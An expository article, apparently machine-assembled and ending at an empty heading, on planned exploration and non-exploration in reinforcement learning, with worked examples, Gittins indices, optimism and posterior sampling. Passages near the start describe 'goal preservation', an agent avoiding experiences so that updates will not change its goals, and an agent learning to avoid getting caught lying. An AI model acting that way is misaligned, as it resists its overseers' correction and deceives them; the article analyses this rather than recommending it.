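# Foresighted exploration and deliberate non-exploration in reinforcement learning agents

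## What exploration is and what it means to plan it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions without being given the right answers. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score better in future. Researchers have used this method to build strong players of backgammon, Atari games and Go.

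A reinforcement learning agent learns only about what it tries. Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain to gain experience the agent would not otherwise have. Most agents explore more or less by chance, but an agent can also plan its exploration. It works out what it could do later with the knowledge, and tries the unfamiliar action if that benefit outweighs the downsides of trying. If not, it deliberately leaves the action alone. Either choice affects what the agent ends up knowing and also what it ends up preferring, because its preferences come from the same experience.

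### The learning loop

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe the usual form of reinforcement learning in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. At each time step, the agent observes a state (its current situation, such as the position on a Go board) and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a number, and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is a run from a starting state to a finishing point, after which the environment resets for the next one.

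In their template, an agent acts, stores each transition (old state, action, reward, new state) in a memory, and refits its estimates to that memory before each new episode. This refitting is the update, the step at which experience changes the policy. Other algorithms update after every action.

The resets are convenient because the agent loses at most one episode to a disastrous trial. Vogelstein (2025) argues that both the resets and the usual assumption that the environment stays the same over time limit the usefulness of reinforcement learning.

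The reward function scores what happens and is not learned by the agent. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. In the episodic setting of Osband and colleagues, the true value of a state is the expected sum of rewards from that state to the end of the episode, V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_τ], where τ is the last step. The true value of an action is the expected sum of the next reward and the value of the state it leads to, Q(s, a) = E[r + V(s′)]. The agent has no access to these true values, only to estimates fitted to its data, and a greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

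Steven Byrnes, who writes on the safety of artificial general intelligence, emphasizes that the kind of agent he describes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* cannot query its reward function about hypothetical cases. It only sees rewards for things that actually happen, as a person finds out whether a film is worth watching twice by watching it again. So the agent evaluates plans with its value function, which may be wrong about anything the agent has not tried. His later post *The technical alignment problem* adds that many different value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, an agent that has lost reward each time someone caught it lying could have learned to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught, since both fit that history.

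Agents also differ in whether they learn to predict what the world will do next. A model-free agent does not, and instead learns values, or a policy, directly from experience. The Q-learner in *Learning to Act*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, is model-free. It keeps an estimate Q[s, a] for each pair of state and action and improves it with experience. A model-based agent learns a predictive model of its world and uses it to compare courses of action before taking one. Byrnes concedes that the category has blurry boundaries. He says that foresighted planning certainly happens in the model-based agents he has in mind, because people wrote it into the architecture, but that it may or may not arise in a model-free agent, depending on what the network learns to compute.

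An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. The simplest way to set it is as a number of steps, T. The other common way is to use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay, so the agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward delayed by ten more steps keeps about 35 per cent of its weight with γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent with γ = 0.99. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

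### Why an agent has to explore

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. Its policy determines which states it visits, and it can learn only from those. Supervised learning, by contrast, fits a model to labelled examples that exist before training starts, and a wrong guess does not change which example comes next.

A greedy agent corrects some errors in its estimates but not others. If it overrates an action, it takes the action, receives less reward than it expected, and lowers the estimate. If it underrates an action, it never takes it, so it gets no evidence that would raise the estimate. Osband and colleagues point out that a poorly understood action with an unattractive estimate could be the best one available, and that the benefit of finding out would recur on every later visit to the state. *Learning to Act* notes that the Q-learning rule specifies how to improve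 the estimates but not which action to take. The agent has reason to exploit, which means taking the action it currently rates highest, but also to sometimes take another action to get a better estimate of it.

An agent has a reason to explore only when experience can reduce its uncertainty. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* (2023) distinguishes this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's incomplete information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and which no amount of experience removes.

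### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between two options in every round. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.6. With probability 0.1, the other option gives 1 in every round, and otherwise it gives 0 in every round. The agent has never tried this option, but a single trial would reveal which is true.

Trying the uncertain option in the first round brings an expected reward of 0.1 and shows the agent whether the option is good. If it is, which has probability 0.1, the agent collects 1 in every later round; otherwise it goes back to the safe option and collects 0.6 a round. The expected reward in each later round is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Over T rounds, trying the option has an expected total reward of 0.1 + 0.64(T − 1), compared with 0.6T for never trying it.

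| Rounds (T) | Try once, then choose | Never try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 6.00 |
| 13 | 7.78 | 7.80 |
| 14 | 8.42 | 8.40 |
| 100 | 63.46 | 60.00 |

The trial gives up 0.5 in the first round and gains an average of 0.04 in each later round. It takes thirteen later rounds to make up the loss, so the trial is worthwhile from T = 14 on. With an endless series of rounds and a discount factor γ, trying is worth 0.1 + 0.64γ/(1 − γ) and never trying is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). Trying is better when γ is above 0.5/0.54, or about 0.93. By the rule of thumb, that corresponds to a horizon of 13.5 steps, which matches the break-even point for a fixed number of rounds.

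Even at a hundred rounds, nine trials in ten lose the agent 0.6 and teach it only that the safe option was right. The average is still positive because the agent gains 40 in the tenth case.

The example also shows why the kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose the other option gives a reward of 1 in a random tenth of all rounds, and the agent knows this. The expected reward from one trial is still 0.1, but the agent now learns nothing from it, so no horizon is long enough to justify the trial.

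### Four behaviours

An agent that considers only the next round compares 0.1 with 0.6 and takes the safe option every round, no matter how many remain. It fails to explore because it is short-sighted, and over a hundred rounds it forgoes 3.46 in expected reward.

Adding noise to its choices gets the same agent to explore. The standard method is ε-greedy, which *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) calls perhaps the simplest and most widely adopted exploration strategy. With probability ε the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the one it rates highest. If ε is 0.1, half of the random picks land on the safe option, so the agent takes the unknown one in 5 per cent of rounds and waits twenty rounds on average for its first trial. If the option turns out to pay nothing, the agent still takes it in 5 per cent of rounds. Osband and colleagues' main complaint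 about such methods is that they never rule out an action the agent already knows to be bad. Over a hundred rounds the noisy agent's expected total is about 60.4, which is slightly better than never trying the unknown option but well short of 63.46. Shrinking ε as learning goes on, as is common, would reduce the waste, but the timing of the first trial would still depend on luck.

In foresighted exploration, an agent that plans over all of its hundred rounds tries the unknown option once, in the first round, because the earlier it learns which option is better, the more rounds it can use that knowledge. It then settles on the better option. If the same agent has only ten rounds, it calculates that trying the unknown option is worth 5.86 and not trying it is worth 6, so it chooses not to try it, which is foresighted non-exploration.

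Over ten rounds, the planning agent and the short-sighted agent behave identically, so a record of what an agent left untried does not show why. Changing the situation can reveal the reason. If there are a hundred rounds instead of ten, the planning agent tries the untried option, while the short-sighted agent still does not. The noisy agent differs from both because it sometimes tries the option even in the last round, when it can no longer use what it learns.

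### Two reasons to decline by plan

In the example, the agent declines the trial because it expects to lose more reward by trying than it would gain from the knowledge in the remaining rounds. The loss here is small and the agent can go straight back to the safe option, but a trial can also lead into a trap, a situation from which the agent cannot recover its former prospects. Declining may then be the better choice however many rounds remain.

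The other reason concerns the update. A trial produces reward as well as information, and the reward changes the agent's value function, and therefore what it pursues afterwards. An agent that can foresee this may count the change itself as a bad result. Byrnes, for example, would not mind finding one day that he preferred strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An agent engages in goal preservation when it judges the future by its current goals, expects a successor with different goals to do badly by them, and acts on that judgement.

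The two reasons for declining an untried option can lead to different choices if the option is certain to pay 1. An agent that declined because of expected loss now takes the option at once. An agent that declined to protect its goals may have even more reason to decline, since a reward well above what its value function predicted would drive a large update. The loss-averse agent also judges every outcome by one fixed standard, whereas exploring could change the goal-protecting agent's standard, so that agent needs a model of its own learning as well as a model of the world.

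### Two senses of a long horizon

When an agent learns over many episodes, "long horizon" can mean either that the agent plans to the end of the current episode or that it takes into account what will happen in later episodes, after updates have changed its policy.

Suppose the hundred rounds of the example are split into ten episodes of ten rounds each, and the unknown option stays the same throughout. For an agent that plans perfectly to the end of its episode, trying the option is worth 5.86 and not trying it is worth 6, so the agent declines. It faces the same choice at the start of every episode, and after a hundred rounds it has still not tried the option, although a trial in the first round would have been worth 3.46 overall. Osband and colleagues call this approach pure exploitation. The agent works out the best policy for the current episode from its best guess about the world, and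 ignores what active exploration would bring in later episodes. It is not short-sighted in the ordinary sense, because it may look many steps ahead within the episode.

The reverse combination is also possible. If each round is its own episode, the agent has nothing to plan for within an episode, but it can still try the unknown option in the first episode because ninety-nine more will follow.

An agent can remember what it learns in round one of an episode and use it in round two. After a reset, it keeps only what it has stored or what the update has written into its learned parts. To plan across episodes, an agent must therefore expect its later self to act on what it learns now, and if the update may also change its goals, a thorough plan must account for that. Many algorithms update after every action, and the same distinction then applies between planning that treats the agent's learned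 parts as fixed and planning that predicts how they will change. An agent needs the second kind of planning to avoid an experience out of concern that the experience would change its goals, however long the episode is.

Foresight across episodes can also come from the algorithm's design rather than the agent's own planning. Before each episode, the method that Osband and colleagues propose randomly draws one value function from those still consistent with the evidence, then follows it greedily. People designed this procedure to learn well over many episodes, but within each episode the agent pursues only the value function it drew. Good exploration is therefore weak evidence that an agent cares about its long-run reward.

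### The names in use

None of these labels is standard. Osband and colleagues call random perturbation of the greedy choice "dithering" and reserve "myopic" for a more careful approach, which tries an action only if it promises reward or immediate information. Their myopic agent would not fail in the two-option example, where the information arrives at once, but it fails when it must take several steps that reduce its reward and give no information before it can learn anything. They call exploration that takes such steps into account "deep". *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) uses "myopic exploration" for ε-greedy and its relatives, the methods that Osband and colleagues call dithering. In a broad sense that covers both usages, myopic exploration ignores later consequences, either by deviating at random or by weighing only the next step.

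Work on planning under incomplete information has its own vocabulary. *Sophisticated Learning* (2023) speaks of "active learning" and "information-seeking", and *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* of "epistemic actions". (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state.)

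Research on animals and people often defines exploration by contrast with exploitation. Peterson (2021) defines exploitation as choosing the most valuable action and exploration as making any other choice. This definition works well for random deviation but less well for planned exploration. If an action's value includes the value of the information it provides, trying the unknown option with a hundred rounds to go is the most valuable action, so an agent that tries it is exploiting and exploring at the same time.

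There are few settled terms for declining to explore. Byrnes uses "deliberate incomplete exploration" for cases where an agent avoids an experience so that its desires will not change. The wider term, "foresighted non-exploration", also covers an agent that is not trying to protect its desires but calculates that exploring is not worthwhile with only ten rounds left.

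## The mathematics of exploring for long-run return

An agent that does not know how its world works can still plan well if it treats its uncertainty as part of its state. It can then evaluate trying something new like any other action, counting what it would learn as one of the consequences. The full calculation is far too large for most problems, so practical methods approximate it, and some keep much more of the planning than others.

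### Beliefs as part of the state

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that knows the whole MDP can compute its best policy without trying anything. A learning agent has only a belief b, which assigns a probability to each MDP it might be facing, and it updates b by Bayes' rule after every observation.

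The solution is to plan over pairs (s, b) of a physical state and a belief. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such a pair a hyperstate and the decision process built from them a Bayes-adaptive MDP. A hyperstate contains everything about the past that bears on the future, so the new process is itself an MDP, and its transition probabilities are known. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points to work by Martin in 1967 and Duff in 2002 for the details. The value of a hyperstate satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

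V(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(r, s′ | s, a, b) · [r + γV(s′, b′)]

The sum runs over every reward r and next state s′ that could follow action a. P(r, s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of that outcome given what the agent knows. It is the average of the outcome's probabilities under all the candidate MDPs, weighted by the belief b. The agent gets the new belief b′ from Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a candidate if the outcome was more likely under that candidate than on average. V(s′, b′) is the best expected return from that point on, and γ discounts it by one step.

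Information enters the equation only through b′. There is no bonus for learning, but an action that teaches the agent something useful leads to hyperstates with higher values, because the agent can choose better there. As *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, optimal exploration therefore reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future return and ignores distracting parts of the world.

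For example, an agent might choose between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and 0 otherwise. The agent's prior for that probability is uniform between 0 and 1. The second button always gives 0.55. After k successes in n presses of the first button, the predicted chance of success on the next press is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the agent only needs to track those two counts. Before any presses the prediction is 1/2, so an agent with only one press left chooses the second button.

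With two presses left, the agent works backwards from the last one. If it tries the unknown button and succeeds, the prediction rises to 2/3 and it presses that button again. If it fails, the prediction drops to 1/3 and it switches to the sure button. The expected total from trying the unknown button first is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108, slightly more than the 1.10 from pressing the sure button twice. This method, called backward induction, is a standard way to solve known MDPs. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) notes that in principle it solves exploration too.

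The resulting policy is "Bayes-optimal", meaning the best possible given the agent's initial belief. An agent that knew the true MDP would do at least as well, and usually better, because it would not have to give up reward to learn about the MDP.

Free information never lowers expected return in this framework, since the agent can always ignore an observation and act as it would have anyway. This assumes that the agent evaluates outcomes with the same reward function before and after it learns. The equation updates the agent's belief but has no term for a change in its reward function.

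### The Gittins index

One family of problems has an exact solution that takes much less computation. In a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, the agent pulls one arm per round and receives its reward. John Gittins showed that the agent can act optimally by rating each arm separately and pulling the one with the highest rating, provided that the arms are independent, each arm changes only when the agent pulls it, and the agent discounts future rewards by γ.

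The rating, or Gittins index, is the sure payment per round that would be exactly as good as having the arm available. More precisely, the agent may pull the arm for as long as it likes and then switch to the sure payment for good. The index is the payment at which it is indifferent between starting on the arm and taking the payment at once. As a formula, it is

G = max over τ of E[Σ γᵗrₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ],

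where both sums run over the rounds before τ, the moment the agent quits, and the agent may choose that moment in light of what it has seen. An arm's index can be well above its expected reward, because the agent can quit if the arm disappoints and stay if it does not. For the unknown option in the earlier example with a safe reward of 0.6, the index is 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ), or 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.92 at γ = 0.99, although the expected reward is only 0.1.

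*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) states the theorem for a wider class of problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses which of several independent random processes to advance by one step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always picks a process with the highest index. With ten arms that each have 100 possible belief states, the agent therefore needs to solve only ten problems of 100 states each, instead of one problem with 100¹⁰ joint hyperstates.

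Their worked example also shows how a one-step calculation can pick the wrong box to open first. An agent holds an open box worth 10 and may open two others at a cost of 1 each, but can keep the contents of only one box. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be the better choice, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6. When the agent can open both, starting with box 1 yields 11.3 on average, because an agent that finds 14 has no reason to open box 2. Starting with box 2 yields 11.4. The indices, which are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, give the right order. The difference of 0.1 is small, but Scully and Terenin cite cases where it is arbitrarily large.

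Most reinforcement learning problems do not meet the theorem's conditions. An action usually moves the agent to a new state with new options, so its worth depends on which actions the agent takes later. In a corridor with a prize at the far end, the first step is worth taking only if the agent also takes all the remaining steps, so no rating of the first step alone can capture its worth. The index can also fail to be optimal in problems much closer to bandits, for example if the rewards of different arms are correlated or if the agent may take a box without opening it. Scully and Terenin call their optimality theorem "rather fragile", but they show that the index often performs well as a rule of thumb where the theorem does not apply.

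### Why exact planning is out of reach

Without the index, the agent has to search a tree of every sequence of actions and outcomes. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, every step multiplies the number of branches by four, so a twenty-step plan has 4²⁰ branches, or about 1.1 trillion. Many branches in the button example lead to the same counts, so the agent can merge them. But when the world has many states, a belief must cover the results of every action in every state, and far fewer branches lead to the same belief.

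Osband and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal policy as the gold standard for exploration but note that the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) likewise calls full Bayesian planning intractable in most cases and names the bandit as an exception. Simulating a few randomly chosen outcomes at each branch of the search tree, instead of considering all of them, helps when the world has very many states, but the tree still grows exponentially with depth. For this reason, most of the planning methods in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, rely on heuristics or approximations.

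### Myopic rules

The simplest shortcut is to explore without planning. An ε-greedy agent with A actions takes each action other than the one with the highest estimated value with probability ε/A. Softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature η sets the amount of randomness. When actions are continuous, such as the torque of a motor, the agent adds Gaussian noise to its preferred action. All three rules use only the agent's best estimates, so they treat an estimate based on one trial the same as an estimate based on a thousand.

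A more careful rule computes the value of information one step ahead:

VOI(a) = E[max Q after observing the result of a] − max Q now

The agent adds this to the immediate reward it expects from a. The rule assigns no value to an observation that could not change the next choice. This is sensible if the agent gets only one observation, but not if several observations together could change that choice.

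Suppose the sure button from the earlier example pays 0.7 instead of 0.55. One success with the unknown button would raise its predicted chance of success to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so a single press has no informational value and the one-step agent never tries it. Over a hundred rounds, an agent does better on average if it presses the unknown button ten times and then settles on whichever button looks better. It will choose the unknown button after eight or more successes, which happens with probability 3/11. Its expected total is 71.3, against 70 for the one-step agent.

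### A chain of twenty choices

The failure is much worse when the agent must pass through several uninformative states to reach an informative one. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a boat on an N by N grid. The boat starts at the top left and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. If it moves right on all N steps, it opens a chest in the bottom right corner, which is equally likely to contain a treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with a reward of −1. Each move right along this path gives a reward of −0.01/N, for a total of −0.01 before the chest's reward. The agent also doesn't know at first which of its two actions moves the boat right in each square.

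With N = 20, an agent that acts at random makes all twenty moves correctly with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in 1,050,000 episodes. With N = 50, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

An ε-greedy agent is slower still. Once it has learned that moving right carries a penalty, its greedy choice is to go left. With ε = 0.1, it then moves right in only 5 per cent of steps, and makes twenty consecutive moves right about once in 10²⁶ episodes. Exploring for the one-step value of information does not help either. After such an agent has learned which action is which in the first square, moving right again carries a small penalty and reveals nothing new immediately, so the agent stops moving right. Osband and colleagues give this agent's learning time as on the order of 2ᴺ episodes in their text, but list it as never learning in their table.

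Over several episodes, though, the trip is worthwhile. The first visit to the chest has an expected value of −0.01, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out. After that, the agent knows whether to return. There is a one-half chance that the chest holds treasure, in which case the agent collects 0.99 in each later episode. The average gain is therefore 0.495 per episode, so a single later episode more than makes up for the expected loss on the first visit. The agent learns fastest by moving right wherever it knows how and guessing elsewhere. Each episode then teaches it about at least one more square on the path, so it needs at most 20 episodes to learn the whole path, and 10.5 on average.

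### Optimism

That strategy was designed for this one problem. A general method that finds it automatically is optimism, which means acting as if the world were as good as the evidence still allows. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, introduce it with the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm for bandits. Before each of T rounds, the algorithm computes a score for every arm a,

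score(a) = average reward so far + √(2 log(T²/δ) / N(a)),

and pulls the arm with the highest one. N(a) is the number of times it has pulled the arm, and δ is a small allowance for error. An untried arm has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every arm once. After that, the bonus halves each time the number of pulls quadruples.

The method works because an arm scores high only if it is good, in which case pulling it is right, or if the agent knows little about it, in which case pulling it shrinks the bonus. An arm whose average reward is Δ below the best one gets roughly 1/Δ² pulls, up to a logarithmic factor, before its score stays below the best arm's. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm, is at most 8√(AT log(T²/δ)) for A arms. This grows more slowly than T, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

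In a world with many states, the algorithm gives a bonus to each state-action pair and then solves the Bellman equation with the bonuses included, so a bonus at the end of a long path raises the value of the first step. On the boat's grid, the optimistic agent assumes that the chest contains treasure until it has looked, moves right whenever it knows how, and finishes within 20 episodes.

General bounds grow polynomially with the size of the problem. If an algorithm's expected regret over K episodes is at most of order √(SAH³K), where S is the number of states and H the length of an episode, then about SAH³/m² episodes are enough to find a policy within a margin m of the best, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The designer gets this policy by picking at random one of the K policies the agent used.

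Such a bound describes how the number of episodes needed grows, and it can be very loose for a short chain. With 20 columns, two actions, 20 steps and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 32 million episodes, which is more than random search needs. With 50 steps, it gives 1.25 billion, and random search needs about a million times as many.

### Posterior sampling and randomised value functions

In posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, the agent draws one complete MDP at random from its belief before each episode, instead of assuming the most favourable one. It computes the best policy for that MDP, follows it to the end of the episode, and updates its belief with what it saw. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) presents posterior sampling as a simple approximation to the optimal policy over hyperstates.

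Before the boat agent has seen the chest, half its draws contain treasure and half contain a bomb. It therefore behaves like the optimist in about half of its episodes and can expect to learn within 40 episodes. The agent must stick to one draw for the whole episode. If it drew again at each step, it would need twenty treasure draws in a row to reach the chest, even with full knowledge of the controls, and would again succeed in only about one episode in a million. Osband and colleagues raise this objection to a method that Dearden and co-authors published in 1998, which resampled at every step.

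Drawing a whole MDP and solving it is feasible only in small problems. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), Osband and colleagues' algorithm, gets a similar effect by fitting a value function to noisy data. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It adds random Gaussian noise to every reward in the agent's memory and draws random starting parameters for the value function.
2. It fits a value function for one step ahead to the noisy rewards.
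3. It uses that function to fit one for two steps ahead, where the target is the noisy reward plus the best value at the next state, and continues in this way up to the planning horizon.
4. The agent acts greedily on the final value function for the entire episode.

If the agent has tried an action a thousand times in some state, the noise in the stored rewards averages out and the estimate is almost the same in every episode. After a single try the noise remains, and in some episodes the estimate is very high. Each fit builds on the one before, so this variation spreads back to the states that lead there, and the agent sometimes takes many steps to reach a single observation. The algorithm has to keep the same noise through all the fits within an episode, because otherwise optimistic and pessimistic noise about the same distant action would partly cancel as it spreads back.

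Fitting an ordinary linear regression to data with this kind of noise produces an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, but in RLSVI the result is only approximate because each step also takes a maximum over actions. Osband and colleagues still prove that, in problems small enough for a table of values, its expected regret over L episodes is at most of order H√(SAHL), up to logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound they cite is smaller by a factor of √H, though they caution that the two bounds are not directly comparable. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), an earlier paper on the algorithm, suggested extending the idea to neural networks by refitting them to random resamples of the data.

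### Which methods value information

Optimism and posterior sampling both explore deeply, but neither considers how much a piece of information would improve later rewards. Suppose one of a hundred doors gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent opens it, and the others give 0. Reading a sign also gives 0 but reveals the right door. An agent that plans over its beliefs spends one round reading the sign and collects 1 in every round after that. An optimistic agent never reads the sign, because any untried door might give 1 and the sign certainly gives 0. A posterior-sampling agent never reads it either, because it always picks the door that gives 1 in the world it has sampled. Both find the right door around the 51st attempt on average. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can explore much more efficiently than either approach in problems with more complex information structures.

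Like ε-greedy, UCB and posterior sampling can still explore in the last round, because in every round UCB adds its bonus and posterior sampling draws at random.

| Method | Episodes to learn the 20-step chain | Reads the sign | Can still explore in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over beliefs | about 10.5 | yes | no |
| One-step value of information | never, or about 2²⁰ | yes | no |
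| ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 | about 10²⁶ | by chance | yes |
| Optimism | at most 20 | no | yes |
| Posterior sampling | about 40 or fewer | no | yes |

RLSVI is grouped with posterior sampling here. The one-step rule assigns value to information, but its horizon is too short to reach any in the chain. In optimistic methods, as in sampling methods, the foresight comes largely from the algorithm's design.

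### When myopic exploration is enough

Despite these failures, ε-greedy often works in practice. It is also easy to run with large neural networks, whereas the known algorithms with strong worst-case guarantees for general value functions require optimisation or sampling that nobody knows how to do efficiently. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Christoph Dann and co-authors ask which problems suit ε-greedy.

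Their answer uses a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap, α. The agent explores by adding the usual random noise to its current greedy policy π. If neither π nor a better policy π′ visits any combination of state and action more than c times as often as this noisy policy does, then π′ contributes (V(π′) − V(π))/√c, where V is expected return. The gap α is the largest such contribution from any π′. It is large if the agent can find a worthwhile improvement close to what it already does, even if the optimal policy is far away.

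Dann and colleagues prove that the agent uses inferior policies in at most about H²d/α² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the problem. They also construct problems where it needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes, so a better proof could not improve the dependence on α. The proofs assume, among other conditions, that the agent's family of value functions includes the true one.

In a maze with a single reward at the exit, 1/α² grows like (A/ε)ᴴ, so ε-greedy needs exponentially many episodes to find the exit. Placing small rewards every B steps along the shortest path lowers the exponent from H to B. For a path of 20 steps with two actions and ε = 0.1, a small reward at every second step reduces 1/α² from about 4 × 10²⁶ to at most 640,000. But small rewards that lead to the wrong corner can make things worse, because the agent follows them, gets stuck, and again needs exponentially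 many episodes to find the exit.

The gap is also large when actions have little effect on which state comes next. If they have no effect, the agent faces a series of separate one-step choices, and a random deviation is enough to learn about an alternative.

Training the agent on several tasks at once can also help. In *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider a corridor with N tasks, whose goals lie one, two and so on up to N steps from the start. When exploring one task, the agent also tries the policies it has learned for the others, with noise added. An agent that can reach the nineteenth position needs only one lucky random action at the end to reach the twentieth.

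With a noise level of 1/(h + 1) at step h, their formula gives a probability of 1/420 that this happens in an episode using the nineteenth policy. The agent picks one of its twenty policies at random for each episode, so the overall chance is about 1 in 8,400. That is still far higher than one in a million, and the total number of episodes grows only polynomially with the length of the corridor. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why ε-greedy succeeds in practice, and why teaching an agent tasks in order of difficulty helps.

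The general theorem needs a set of tasks that covers the problem thoroughly. In a small environment where values are stored in a table, this means one task for each combination of state and time step, all with the same transition probabilities. Whoever chose the tasks has therefore done the planning in advance.

Recent theory has also improved the guarantees for agents that learn from their own current policy. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) proves that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the number of samples such an agent needs grows only with 1/m² for a margin m, and gives a bound that does not depend on the algorithm. But the method requires the agent to visit every state, which the paper lists as a deficiency. If one of those states is a trap, a bound on the number of samples does not account for the harm of entering it.

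## When an optimal agent should stop exploring or never start

An agent that plans its exploration stops once exploring further would lose more expected reward than it gains, which can happen long before the agent has identified the best option. If a single trial could ruin it, the agent may never start exploring. In both cases, it chooses not to explore only because this gives it more expected reward.

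### Settling on the worse option

The classic result on stopping comes from an economics paper, Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). It considers a monopolist who does not know how demand depends on price and can choose from a finite set of prices. Each price is like a bandit arm, because charging it earns some profit and reveals something about demand. The seller could identify the best price with any desired confidence by experimenting long enough, but Rothschild showed that a seller who maximises discounted profit may stop earlier and charge the wrong price forever. Economists call this incomplete learning.

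In the two-button example from the discussion of Bayesian planning, one button has an unknown success rate and the other always gives 0.55. With γ = 0.9, pressing the sure button forever is worth 5.5. Pressing the unknown button once, then staying with it after a success or switching to the sure button after a failure, is worth about 5.98, so the agent starts with the unknown button.

If the first press fails, the predicted chance of success drops to 1/3. Pressing again is then worth less than 5.46, even if the agent would learn the button's exact success rate after two more presses. The agent therefore switches to the sure button. Pressing it gives no information about the other button, so the agent's estimate stays at 1/3 and it never switches back.

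Suppose the unknown button's true success rate is 0.8. Its first press fails one time in five, so if agents leave after a single failure, at least one in five settles for 0.55 forever. With γ = 0.99, an agent stays after one failure but leaves if the first three presses all fail, which happens to one agent in 125.

The agent stops exploring because it discounts future rewards. Each further press of the unknown button sacrifices immediate reward, equal to the difference between 0.55 and the reward the agent expects from that button. The benefit is the chance that the button is better, multiplied by the gain per round and by the roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds that count. A run of failures reduces that chance but leaves the number of rounds unchanged, so the sacrifice eventually exceeds the benefit. An agent that maximized only its average reward over an endless future could keep checking at longer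 and longer intervals, because the average reward lost per round would approach zero.

*Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* reports that Banks and Sundaram proved in 1992 that whenever an optimal strategy with a constant discount factor selects an arm, it has a positive probability of selecting that arm forever.

Learning is incomplete in the button example because the option the agent settles on provides no information about the alternative. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied arms that do provide such information. In their model, the average reward of each arm is η + uZ. The agent knows η and u for every arm, but not Z, a single number that all the arms share. If u is never zero, every pull gives evidence about Z and therefore about every arm. The agent then learns Z whichever arms it pulls, so even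 a greedy agent settles on the best arm with probability 1.

Adding one arm with u = 0 makes it possible again for the agent to settle permanently on a worse arm. Pulling that arm leaves the agent's belief unchanged, so the agent pulls it again in every later round. Mersereau and colleagues call this arm a retirement option. They show that, with normally distributed unknowns, both the greedy and the optimal agent have a positive probability of retiring when another arm is better, provided that retirement is the best choice for some value of Z.

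A seller who can charge any price, rather than one from a short list, can experiment by changing the price very slightly. This makes trials cheaper, but learning can still stall. Suppose demand follows one of two curves that predict the same sales at a price of 10. The seller then learns nothing about which curve is right by charging 10, and very little by charging 10.01.

*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) analyses a seller whose belief is close to the point at which the uninformative price is best. The closer the belief gets to that point, the less informative the next experiment is and the less the belief moves. Suppose each observation multiplies the distance to that point by either 1/2 or 3/2, with equal probability. The distance stays the same on average, but one step of each kind leaves it at three quarters of what it was, so the belief tends to move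 towards the point and stay near it.

Loertscher and McLennan prove that such learning traps exist for agents that value the future, but only if the discount factor is small enough. When γ is close to 1, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake, and the agent does better to jump to a clearly different price. Patience therefore helps more with a continuous range of actions than with separate arms, where an optimal agent can settle on the worse option at any γ below 1.

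Customers can also make experiments less useful by rejecting prices strategically. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing.

### A trap in the two-option example

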